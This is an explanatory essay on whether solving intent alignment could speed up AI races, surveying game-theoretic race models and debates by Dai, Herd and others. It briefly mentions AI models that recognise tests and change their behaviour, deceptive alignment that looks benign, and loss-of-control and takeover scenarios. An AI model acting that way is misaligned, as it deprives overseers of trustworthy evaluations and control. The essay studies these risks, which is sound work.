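# Would Solving Intent Alignment Remove a Brake on AI Races?

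## The claim that fear of losing control slows AI races

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states speed up AI development because each gains by being ahead of the others. The usual worry is that developers in a race will neglect safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, warns that intense competition may lower the chance that developers do enough work to keep AI under control. Some writers also worry that success in this work could intensify the race. Companies and governments may be holding back partly because they fear building an AI that nobody can control. If a new method made AI reliably obedient, they would lose that fear and might race harder, toward dangers that obedience would not prevent.

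The technical name for this kind of obedience is intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", and he called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a head of state who means to invade a neighbouring country has an AI work on the plan. The AI searches honestly for gaps in the neighbour's air defences, warns the operator when a step looks likely to fail, checks before doing anything drastic, and stops on command. It is fully intent-aligned, because the definition does not depend on the neighbour's interests.

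Christiano deliberately defined intent alignment narrowly. The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to please. It also doesn't cover which aims are good. *Intent alignment without moral alignment* leaves that to a separate project, moral alignment, which works out what people ought to intend AI to do. Other writers use "value alignment" for an AI whose own values match those of humanity at large. Such an AI would presumably refuse to plan the invasion. The worry about races therefore concerns AI that obeys particular operators, and it applies much less to AI with broadly humane values.

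### The premises and what would refute them

The argument has four premises:

1. The people who direct the leading AI projects fear misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend.
2. That fear makes them develop or deploy AI more slowly than they otherwise would.
3. A reliable method of making AI obedient would remove the fear.
4. The faster race that follows carries dangers that obedience does not remove: war, seizure of power, the spread of powerful AI into many hands, and misuse.

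Wei Dai makes a version of this claim in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem in it, so solving the visible ("legible") problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ("illegible") ones.

The people in charge may not fear losing control of AI at all. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. Politicians may be more dismissive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to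 treat superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains, as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Private papers or testimony showing that the heads of the main projects think the same way would refute the claim that fear of losing control slows AI races.

Sincere fear of losing control might also fail to change what anyone does. Developers who believe in the danger but continue at full speed would be evidence against the claim. A commenter on Dai's post called the belief that fear does change behavior "the halt assumption" and offered a counterexample. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. This is weak evidence about what officials would do if they feared a loss of control, because the incident was embarrassing but hardly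 anyone thought it was the start of one. Dai replied to a similar objection that the argument survives if it is restated in terms of whichever safety problems do hold up deployment.

Christiano's definition of alignment gives some reason to doubt that obedience would remove the fear. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still overlook a disastrous side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A cautious developer could still fear a well-meaning system's mistakes, or a rival who has not adopted the new method. If AI systems became much more obedient and the pace of development did not change, that would count against the premise, though one would have to separate the effect of obedience from everything else that sets the pace.

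Other dangers would remain if intent alignment were solved, though they are harder to measure than to list. Rendall and colleagues name three risks for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Intent alignment directly addresses only the third. People can also misuse alignment techniques themselves. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) links current alignment methods to possible and actual cases of censorship and manipulation. Refuting this premise would require showing that a world of obedient AIs is fairly safe, for instance because defence keeps up with attack.

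All four premises could hold without intent alignment making the world more dangerous, because it also removes a danger. People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. This can offset some of the gain, all of it, or more than all of it, and only in the last case would the world have been better off without the improvement. One of Dai's commenters was suspicious of arguments that a plainly good change becomes bad because other people will respond badly to it, and noted that the standard reply is "good things are good". Dai pointed out that the familiar case against making AI more capable is the same kind of argument, since that harm also depends on other people deploying the result too early. The commenter thought capabilities research was more directly harmful. Neither had a way to estimate how much more risk people would take in response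 to intent alignment, and the answer to their dispute depends on that.

### Fear and friction

Unsolved alignment could slow a race in two largely separate ways. Developers may fear a disaster that would harm them along with everyone else. An AI that ignores instructions is also hard for companies to sell and for armies to use, whether or not the buyers fear a catastrophe. *The Alignment Trap* (2024) relies on this second effect when it argues that more controllable AI is more commercially viable, attracts more investment and so speeds development.

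Fear of losing control restrains only people who believe in a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen. Evidence of its effect would be finished systems that developers chose to withhold. The friction caused by unreliable products also restrains sceptics, and it would show up as lost orders and cancelled projects. Developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce this friction, so it probably declines a little with each more reliable product. Fear could last through years of better products and then vanish quickly once leaders decided that someone had solved the problem.

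In practice, delays caused by fear of losing control are hard to tell apart from delays to fix product defects. When asked for examples of safety problems that hold up releases, Dai suggested "wokeness" at xAI and, at most companies, a model that expresses a desire to cause human extinction or helps terrorists on request. The first is purely a product defect. The others are also product defects, and a company would want to fix them before launch even if it had no fear of losing control.

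Fear among voters and regulators can also put pressure on developers. *Want to win the AGI race?* expects public alarm about rogue AI to grow as systems improve, and mentions polls in which a majority already wanted AI regulated much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Campaigners against racing draw on the same alarm. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers no, because modern techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Campaigners who rely only on this argument lose it if the techniques improve. Dai made this criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI takeover, arguing that after an alignment breakthrough the public and policymakers would see no reason to keep holding back, even though plenty of other safety problems would remain.

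### Real and believed solutions

Leaders' fear of losing control depends on what they believe about alignment, and they can be wrong. They will hold back unnecessarily if nobody trusts a method that works. If everybody trusts a method that does not work, developers will move faster with a system that may still escape their control, which is worse than having a working method or knowing that they lack one.

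Rendall and colleagues argue that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies and the public complacent, just as the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever. They give evidence that leading AI models can frequently recognise when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, which makes it easier to imagine a system that only appears aligned. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears benign. In that case, a clean test record would falsely reassure leaders.

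In a middle case, the restraint ends even though leaders make no mistake. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing down, but concedes that as people learn more about alignment risk, the available ways of slowing down may no longer be worth their downsides, even if significant misalignment risk remains. A commenter on *The Alignment Trap* suggested that the worst actors, who want to use AI to grab power, may also worry that the AI will take over from them, and that safety techniques that merely seem good could be enough to persuade them to go ahead.

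### Herd's argument

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) describes what might follow a real solution to alignment. Herd works on alignment and wrote the post partly out of doubt about whether to continue.

Herd argues that the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, will follow their owners' instructions. This is because people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's, and because an AI that follows instructions is easier to build than one with good values of its own. If progress is fairly gradual, the first owner will have no overwhelming advantage. To carry out a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building AGI, the owner would then have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and monitor the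 world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, so the owner may not dare to try. If nobody tries, AGI will spread, and the systems will soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, which means making themselves more intelligent without human help.

Herd compares the resulting situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and a single round. In this game, each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better by cooperating. Any owner can order an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, keep improving itself, and attack once it has a weapon that will work. The first owner to do so probably wins. The most vicious have an advantage because better people will hesitate to risk mass destruction. AIs that follow their orders could therefore bring about extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

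Herd's post argues that dangers remain even if AGI is obedient. This argument doesn't depend on fear having slowed anyone beforehand, so it supports the fourth premise but doesn't test the first two. Fear as a restraint comes up only late in the comments, where a reader suggested that anyone clever enough to build such a machine would see that it would destroy its owner too. Herd answered that an aligned AGI would not do that, and added, "If I thought ordering an AGI to self-improve was suicidal, I'd be relieved."

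One commenter saw a contradiction, since a first attack that wins is a pivotal act, and if pivotal acts are too hard, the first attacker cannot keep new rivals from appearing. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, and that the real worry was that the worst person would perform it. Another commenter argued that defenders can also grow their resources exponentially, which leaves the balance between attack and defence unchanged. Herd maintained that attack has the physical advantage, since nobody can easily build something that withstands a nuclear weapon, but conceded that "the reality is unknown". A third doubted that early AGI could be hidden, because it would probably still need a large cluster of commercial chips to improve itself, and such clusters are hard to run in secret. Herd accepted that the scenario has to wait for roughly human-level robotics,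 which might take ten years or less.

One reader also objected that every owner would have superhuman advice, and that their AIs would tell them if cooperating served them better than fighting. Herd was not sure it would. Another reader argued that peaceful owners would always outnumber an aggressor and could combine against one, as states can against a nuclear attacker. Herd doubted that numbers would matter against an AGI that had its own factories and needed no allies, but the exchange suggested to him that some form of mutually assured destruction might be workable after all. The objection about defence seems the most serious, because owners would feel pressure to strike first only if attacking would win, and Herd offers little evidence that it would.

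After the discussion, Herd added to the post that none of the suggestions seemed workable. Humanity might survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. Herd also reversed one step of the original argument and now expected the first owners to attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGI spread. Herd's remaining hope was that the danger would become viscerally obvious to the first people who talked with a superhuman AGI. They would then declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely to win over other governments, enforce the ban with their own AGI and as little force as possible, and use that AGI to solve value alignment. This would require people to hold back because they feared what others would do with obedient AI, since they would no longer fear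 the AI itself.

### Three replies

Critics can answer the claim in three main ways. First, the fear of losing control may be too weak a restraint to matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to derive that a catastrophe common to all players has no effect on whether each one waits. Second, other shared dangers may replace that fear, because rivals who trust their own AIs still have reason to fear a war or a ruthless first strike. Third, controllable AI may make agreements easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments.

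## Race models in which safety costs performance

Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much extra risk people might take in response to a safety improvement. Their models start from a safety-performance tradeoff, in which making a system safer also makes it weaker or delays its completion. Researchers call this loss of performance or time the safety tax. A breakthrough in alignment would lower the tax, and developers could then either keep the benefit as extra safety or use it to gain speed and power.

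### Teams that skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

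A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The team also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from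 which no team can gain by changing only its own.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. With five teams and the original enmity, the risk is 80%.

The maximum capability μ determines how much of a lead a team can buy by skipping precautions. Dropping all of them adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if they range only up to 0.1, it nearly always does. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams with enmity 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

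| Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every column, risk falls as μ rises, because skipping precautions adds less to a team's lead. Risk also tends to rise when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the second team, so it takes few when that team is close behind. The effect of knowledge may depend on the details of the model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

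An alignment breakthrough could have two opposite effects in this model. It might reduce how much precautions slow a team down. If complete safety slowed a team half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and the risk would fall. The breakthrough might instead make AI safer even when teams take no precautions, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not consider. Suppose a team that takes no precautions now has a 20% chance of building a safe AI instead of none, and precautions close the remaining gap. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the same derivation gives a disaster risk of 60%, up from 50%, because both teams cut their precautions from a half to a quarter. The chance of a safe AI without precautions would have to exceed 50% before the race became safer than it was before the breakthrough.

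Enmity can change too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of its winnings to good causes. Losing is then less bad for each firm, so all of them behave as if enmity were lower. If they pledge half of the prize, and each firm considers the prize going to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by more than a third. Intent alignment might raise enmity by making the prize larger, since a rival's obedient AI would carry out the rival's aims.

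### Two states and a risky technology

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the teams choose once and cannot wait for safer technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that can wait as they compete over many rounds for a military or political advantage. Each state has a level of technical knowledge, 1, 2 or 3, and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a shared disaster, such as an unintended nuclear war. At level 3, however, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

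After a disaster each state receives −1. Otherwise the winner receives 0 and the loser −e, where the enmity e is between 0 and 1. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer the disaster, which gives them a reason to be careful.

If the most powerful version is made safer and the states behave as before, the risk of disaster falls or stays the same. But a state that was waiting or using the weaker version may now decide that the powerful one is safe enough. Stafford and colleagues work through an example with enmity of 0.3, in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If each use of the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states use the powerful version once they are tied. Below about 17%, each state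 always deploys the most powerful version it has. The total risk over the race jumps each time a safety improvement brings the risk per use below one of these thresholds.

With the paper's numbers, two states tied at level 2 both use the weaker version when the powerful version carries a 25% risk, and the total risk of disaster is about 9%. If researchers cut the 25% to 15%, both states switch to the powerful version and the total risk rises to about 16%. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to bring the total risk below its original level.

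The model often has more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues report the safest. They therefore assume that rival states hold back together whenever that is possible. If the states were already stuck in a reckless equilibrium, the same improvement would make them safer.

In this model, higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, but it does make a safety improvement more likely to help. Bitter rivals would use the powerful version even without the improvement, so they have less restraint to give up. Friendlier rivals hold back more, so an improvement has to be larger to outweigh their loss of restraint.

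The effect of relative knowledge also depends on enmity. A laggard with high enmity will gamble on crude technology that has a decent chance of working. If its knowledge catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more careful. When enmity is moderate or the crude technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger grows as it catches up. So giving an alignment method to the state that is behind could either calm it or bring it into the race. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small safety advance until it has become a large one, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states prefer it. They don't think sharing safety research is always harmful.

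### One lab deciding how much to deploy

Safety work can backfire even without a rival. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single lab. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab observes S and then chooses C, which is how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. Trammell measures C by its benefit to the lab and sets C = 0 at the highest level with no risk of catastrophe.

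The probability of survival is P = exp(−C/S), where exp(x) means the number 2.718... raised to the power x. More capability lowers P and more safety work raises it. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and survival is worth C + k. The constant k measures how much better the lab thinks life without risky AI would be than a catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

(C + k) × exp(−C/S).

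The derivative with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]. It equals zero when C = S − k, so that is how much the lab deploys, unless the answer is negative, in which case it deploys nothing risky. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives P = exp(−(1 − k/S)). The effect of more safety work now depends on k:

- If k is negative, the lab thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. It already deploys a lot, and it offsets only part of any new safety work. Survival becomes more likely.
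- If k is zero, the lab offsets all of it. Survival has a probability of exp(−1), about 37%, however much safety work anyone does.
- If k is positive, safety work backfires. While S is below k, the lab deploys nothing risky and survival is certain. As S rises above k, the probability of survival falls toward 37%.

Trammell thinks a positive k is the most typical case, since most people would prefer a world without advanced AI to extinction. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

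The result is less strange if safety work is thought of as lowering the risk at any given level of capability. With this survival formula, doubling S lets the lab double C at the same level of risk, and the lab responds by choosing more capability. Trammell compares this to a government that makes carrots cheaper by funding better carrot farming. Shoppers will probably buy more carrots (capability), but they may buy more, fewer, or the same number of potatoes (survival).

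Trammell points out that the extreme results assume more capability always brings the lab more benefit. That assumption fails in aviation, where passengers would gain little from the most reckless flying possible. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work therefore greatly reduced crashes per flight. Where the benefits of capability have a ceiling, Trammell expects a U-shaped pattern, with the chance of survival first falling and then rising as safety work accumulates.

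### The same breakthrough for a cautious firm and a reckless one

Adding a ceiling to Trammell's model shows why the firm's starting point matters. Suppose no firm gains anything by deploying more than C = 30. A cautious firm has k = 10 and deploys C = S − k up to that ceiling, while a reckless firm ignores the danger and always deploys 30. Both start with S = 20, and then a breakthrough doubles S to 40. The last row shows a second doubling.

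| Safety work S | Cautious firm deploys | Its risk of catastrophe | Reckless firm deploys | Its risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 39% | 30 | 78% |
| 40 | 30 | 53% | 30 | 53% |
| 80 | 30 | 31% | 30 | 31% |

The first breakthrough cuts the reckless firm's risk by 25 percentage points and raises the cautious firm's by 14. The cautious firm is still better off by its own standards, since it chose to accept more danger in return for three times the capability. People who share the danger but not the benefits are worse off. The cautious firm's risk would fall below its starting level only if safety work more than tripled, to above 60.

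The table counts only catastrophes from loss of control. War, the seizure of power and other dangers that intent alignment does not remove presumably grow with the capability that firms deploy. The cautious firm triples its deployment after the breakthrough, so these dangers could increase even if its risk of losing control fell. The reckless firm deploys the same amount as before, so it does not increase them.

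A model with several competing firms leads to a similar conclusion about who benefits. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users set up two races and compare them. Modeling Cooperation, the group that helped build the app, explains the results in terms of a "performance boundary", the point at which any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Reckless firms are already there and cannot respond to a safety improvement by going faster, so every improvement reduces risk. Cautious firms are well below the boundary. They may completely offset small safety improvements by going faster, and total safety rises only when alignment becomes cheap enough for them to reach the boundary.

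Modeling Cooperation is much less worried about outright backfire than Trammell's formula suggests. In the app, a safety improvement raises total risk only if it works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. The group calls both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Trammell's survival formula comes close to making the first assumption, because doubling S supports doubling C at any level. An alignment method that worked on today's systems but failed on much stronger ones would give firms less reason to build the stronger ones.

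The group also mentions that its model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement could itself raise the performance ceiling. Even reckless firms would then take some extra risk. Intent alignment could well raise the ceiling, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful. If the first breakthrough in the table also doubled the ceiling from 30 to 60, the reckless firm would deploy 60 and its risk would stay at 78%.

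A commenter on Trammell's post argued that risk compensation is a problem only if developers show "meaningful restraint", as the cautious firm does, by holding back a lot from what they could achieve if they were not worried about safety. The commenter did not think developers were doing this and thought they might never do so, in which case safety work would be straightforwardly good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time but saw a good chance of more as AI became more dangerous. The commenter also argued that, where risk compensation is a problem, much technical safety work has a benefit because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are. This would make it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer presses ahead while the others wait.

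### Partial offsets and the safety tax

In more detailed models, faster racing can offset only part of the benefit of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the starting scenario, the share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs did not speed up, that chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

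These figures are illustrations, as Gan says. The 75% comes from a scenario by another group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would start at the assumed speed. The partial offset is still informative, because the labs in the model are free to speed up and have strong reasons to. The labs were already racing hard before the improvement, so they resemble the reckless firm in the table more than the cautious one.

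How the safety tax changes as AI gets stronger also matters. Jensen and colleagues study firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's performance is proportional to the computing it uses for performance, raised to the power β. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to the computing it uses for safety, raised to the power α, and inversely proportional to its performance, raised to the power θ. A high θ means stronger systems are much harder to make safe. If a firm doubles the computing it uses for each, its odds are multiplied by 2 to the power (α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by about 29% when θ is 2 and rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5.

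For identical firms, cheaper computing power therefore makes the race more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β and safer when θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model with algebra, so they checked this and their other claims by computer at many combinations of values. By this logic, an alignment method that lowered θ below α/β would make today's systems safer and would also cause growth in computing power to reduce the danger instead of increasing it, because firms would find it worthwhile to spend enough of the new computing on precautions.

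Firms' beliefs can undermine this result. In the same model, a firm that thinks safety is easy to achieve sees less need to invest in it, whether or not it is right. Trammell also considers labs that misjudge the risk and finds that their mistakes can increase risk compensation, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on whether a lab overestimates the benefit of the new safety work in particular. A lab that has always been somewhat too optimistic may respond to a breakthrough much as a well-informed lab would, but one that believes a breakthrough has solved alignment, when it has only helped a little, will add far more risk than the breakthrough removed.

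### Evidence on how people respond

Theory allows for almost any amount of risk compensation, so the size of the effect has to be measured. The classic case is car safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Trammell recounts that many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. The evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series.

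Competition probably explains some of the difference. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is significantly more likely to win, while a commuter gains a few minutes. AI developers in a close race are more like racing drivers in this respect, provided that fear of a crash is what limits their speed. The studies that found no compensation may also have missed slow changes, since drivers take time to notice that their cars have become safer. Trammell guesses that compensation is usually partial, and that AI researchers who see no reaction in the month after a safety paper should not conclude that there will be none.

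*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to an AI race. In it, 338 people played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything in a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

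Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than players facing 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. However, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and falling behind also seemed to push them toward it. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses they had not planned in advance, so the patterns need a fresh test.

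If AI developers behaved like these players, making AI safer would not speed them up much, because the danger was not holding them back much. The experiment is only weak evidence about developers, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and that player stood to lose a payment for an online task. The people who run AI projects would be risking their own lives and everyone else's. A group added later, with a 10% maximum, differed more from the other two, although the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. A breakthrough that turned a grave danger into a small one might therefore change behaviour more than the step from 90% to 60% did.

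## Race models in which shared danger sustains restraint

A disaster that would ruin every competitor gives each of them a reason to slow down, but a developer that slows down alone may only give a rival the lead. The outcome depends largely on how the rival responds. In 2026 economists published models in which competitors watch each other and adjust. In some cases, all of them keep to a safe pace because they fear a common disaster, even without an agreement or a regulator. Making the technology less dangerous can end that restraint.

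### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a common hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs if none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore everything else a disaster would destroy, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms took those losses into account.

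A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). The constant α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

Racing means going at full speed forever. Pacing means advancing together along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless safety is already too far behind. For a constant hazard h above the threshold, the possible outcomes are:

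- **Only racing**, if h is below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- **Racing or pacing**, if h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Both are equilibria.
- **Only pacing**, if h is above (1 − g)α. Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing racing with pacing for firms that start level at the threshold. Racing makes their profits grow faster, by (1 − g)(α − β), but exposes them to the hazard. If the extra growth is larger than the hazard, racing is worth more than pacing. Neither firm can then deter the other from racing, because a firm at full speed earns at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.

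The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race no matter what. The firm can slow to the threshold until the rival catches up, which avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than the lost growth. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this alone if the other is determined to race.

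These three results cover strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the current threshold. Firms might also make threats and promises based on what has happened so far. Fudenberg and Koh prove that even then, two firms that start level at the threshold must race forever if two conditions hold:

h < (1 − g)(α − β) and r + h > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

The condition on r requires the firms to discount the future enough. More patient firms might gain from an arrangement in which one of them builds a long lead. They still would not pace forever, since racing is worth more to them.

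### Lower hazard and faster safety progress

We can check the two conditions with an example in which time is measured in years and α = 0.3, β = 0.1, r = 0.45, g = 0.5 and h = 0.08. With these values, a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 35% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. A year above the threshold carries roughly an 8% risk of disaster.

The hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The condition on discounting also holds, because r + h = 0.53, which exceeds (0.09 + 0.01)/0.2 = 0.5. Both firms therefore race forever, knowing that a disaster is certain eventually. Racing is worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)), or 3.03 times a firm's starting annual profit, while pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 2.86 times.

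If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.8, pacing is worth 3.45 times the starting profit and racing is still worth 3.03. Both cutoffs fall below the hazard of 0.08, so pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium. At g = 0.7, either pacing or racing could happen.

| Speed of safety progress g | Only racing below | Only pacing above | Outcome at a hazard of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Racing |
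| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Pacing |

Safety progress that lowers the hazard has the opposite effect. Suppose g is 0.5 again and the hazard starts at 0.2, which is above the upper cutoff. Two firms that are level at the threshold can pace forever without risk. If researchers then cut the hazard to 0.08, both firms race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years rises from zero to 55%.

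Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, a higher hazard, faster safety progress and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps mainly because pacing firms then give up less growth, but it does not always rule out racing. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

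An alignment breakthrough could therefore weaken or strengthen restraint. A technique that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research lowers the hazard. A method that keeps producing better safety techniques raises g. A single jump in the threshold changes neither, so the firms race safely up to the new threshold and then face the same choice as before. Pacing can also be fast. At g = 0.8, capabilities grow at 80% of full speed, so any danger that comes from capability itself arrives almost as soon as it would in a race.

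The example's discount rate of 45% a year is high. At 30%, the condition on discounting would fail, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the firms race forever. But permanent pacing would still be impossible at a hazard of 0.08 and g = 0.5.

### The danger that remains

None of this shows that solving alignment would make the world more dangerous. If misalignment is the only source of the hazard, solving it completely reduces the hazard to zero. The firms then race without harming anyone, and with the example's numbers, each firm's prospects rise to 4 times its starting profit. Faster AI development is bad in this model only if a disaster can still happen, so the worry about intent alignment depends on a second danger, such as war, that obedient AI does not remove.

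But rivals may also fear the second danger. Suppose that going above the threshold carries a hazard of 0.06 from misalignment and another 0.06 from war, and that pacing avoids both. With g = 0.5, the total of 0.12 lies between the cutoffs, so the firms can pace. Solving alignment completely leaves only the 0.06 from war, which is too little to restrain them. They race, and the chance of war within ten years rises from zero to 45%. If the hazard from war were 0.12, it would sustain pacing by itself.

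In this example, solving alignment backfires only if the firms were pacing beforehand and the danger of war is large enough to matter but too small to restrain them. If they were already racing, removing misalignment cuts the chance of disaster within ten years from 70% to 45%.

Competitors might also underestimate the danger of war, or expect the harm to fall on others. A remaining war hazard of 0.12 might then not be enough to restrain them. Pacing AI development to keep in step with alignment research might also fail to reduce the danger, since it may do little to reassure a rival that expects an attack.

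By contrast, a danger that only the loser faces, such as domination by the winner, resembles a higher β in the model, since each firm suffers more from its rival's progress. This reduces the lower cutoff and leaves the upper one unchanged. Mutual pacing becomes possible at a lower hazard because a mutual race is less rewarding, but a firm that expects its rival to race has no more reason to slow down than before.

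### When a moratorium serves both states

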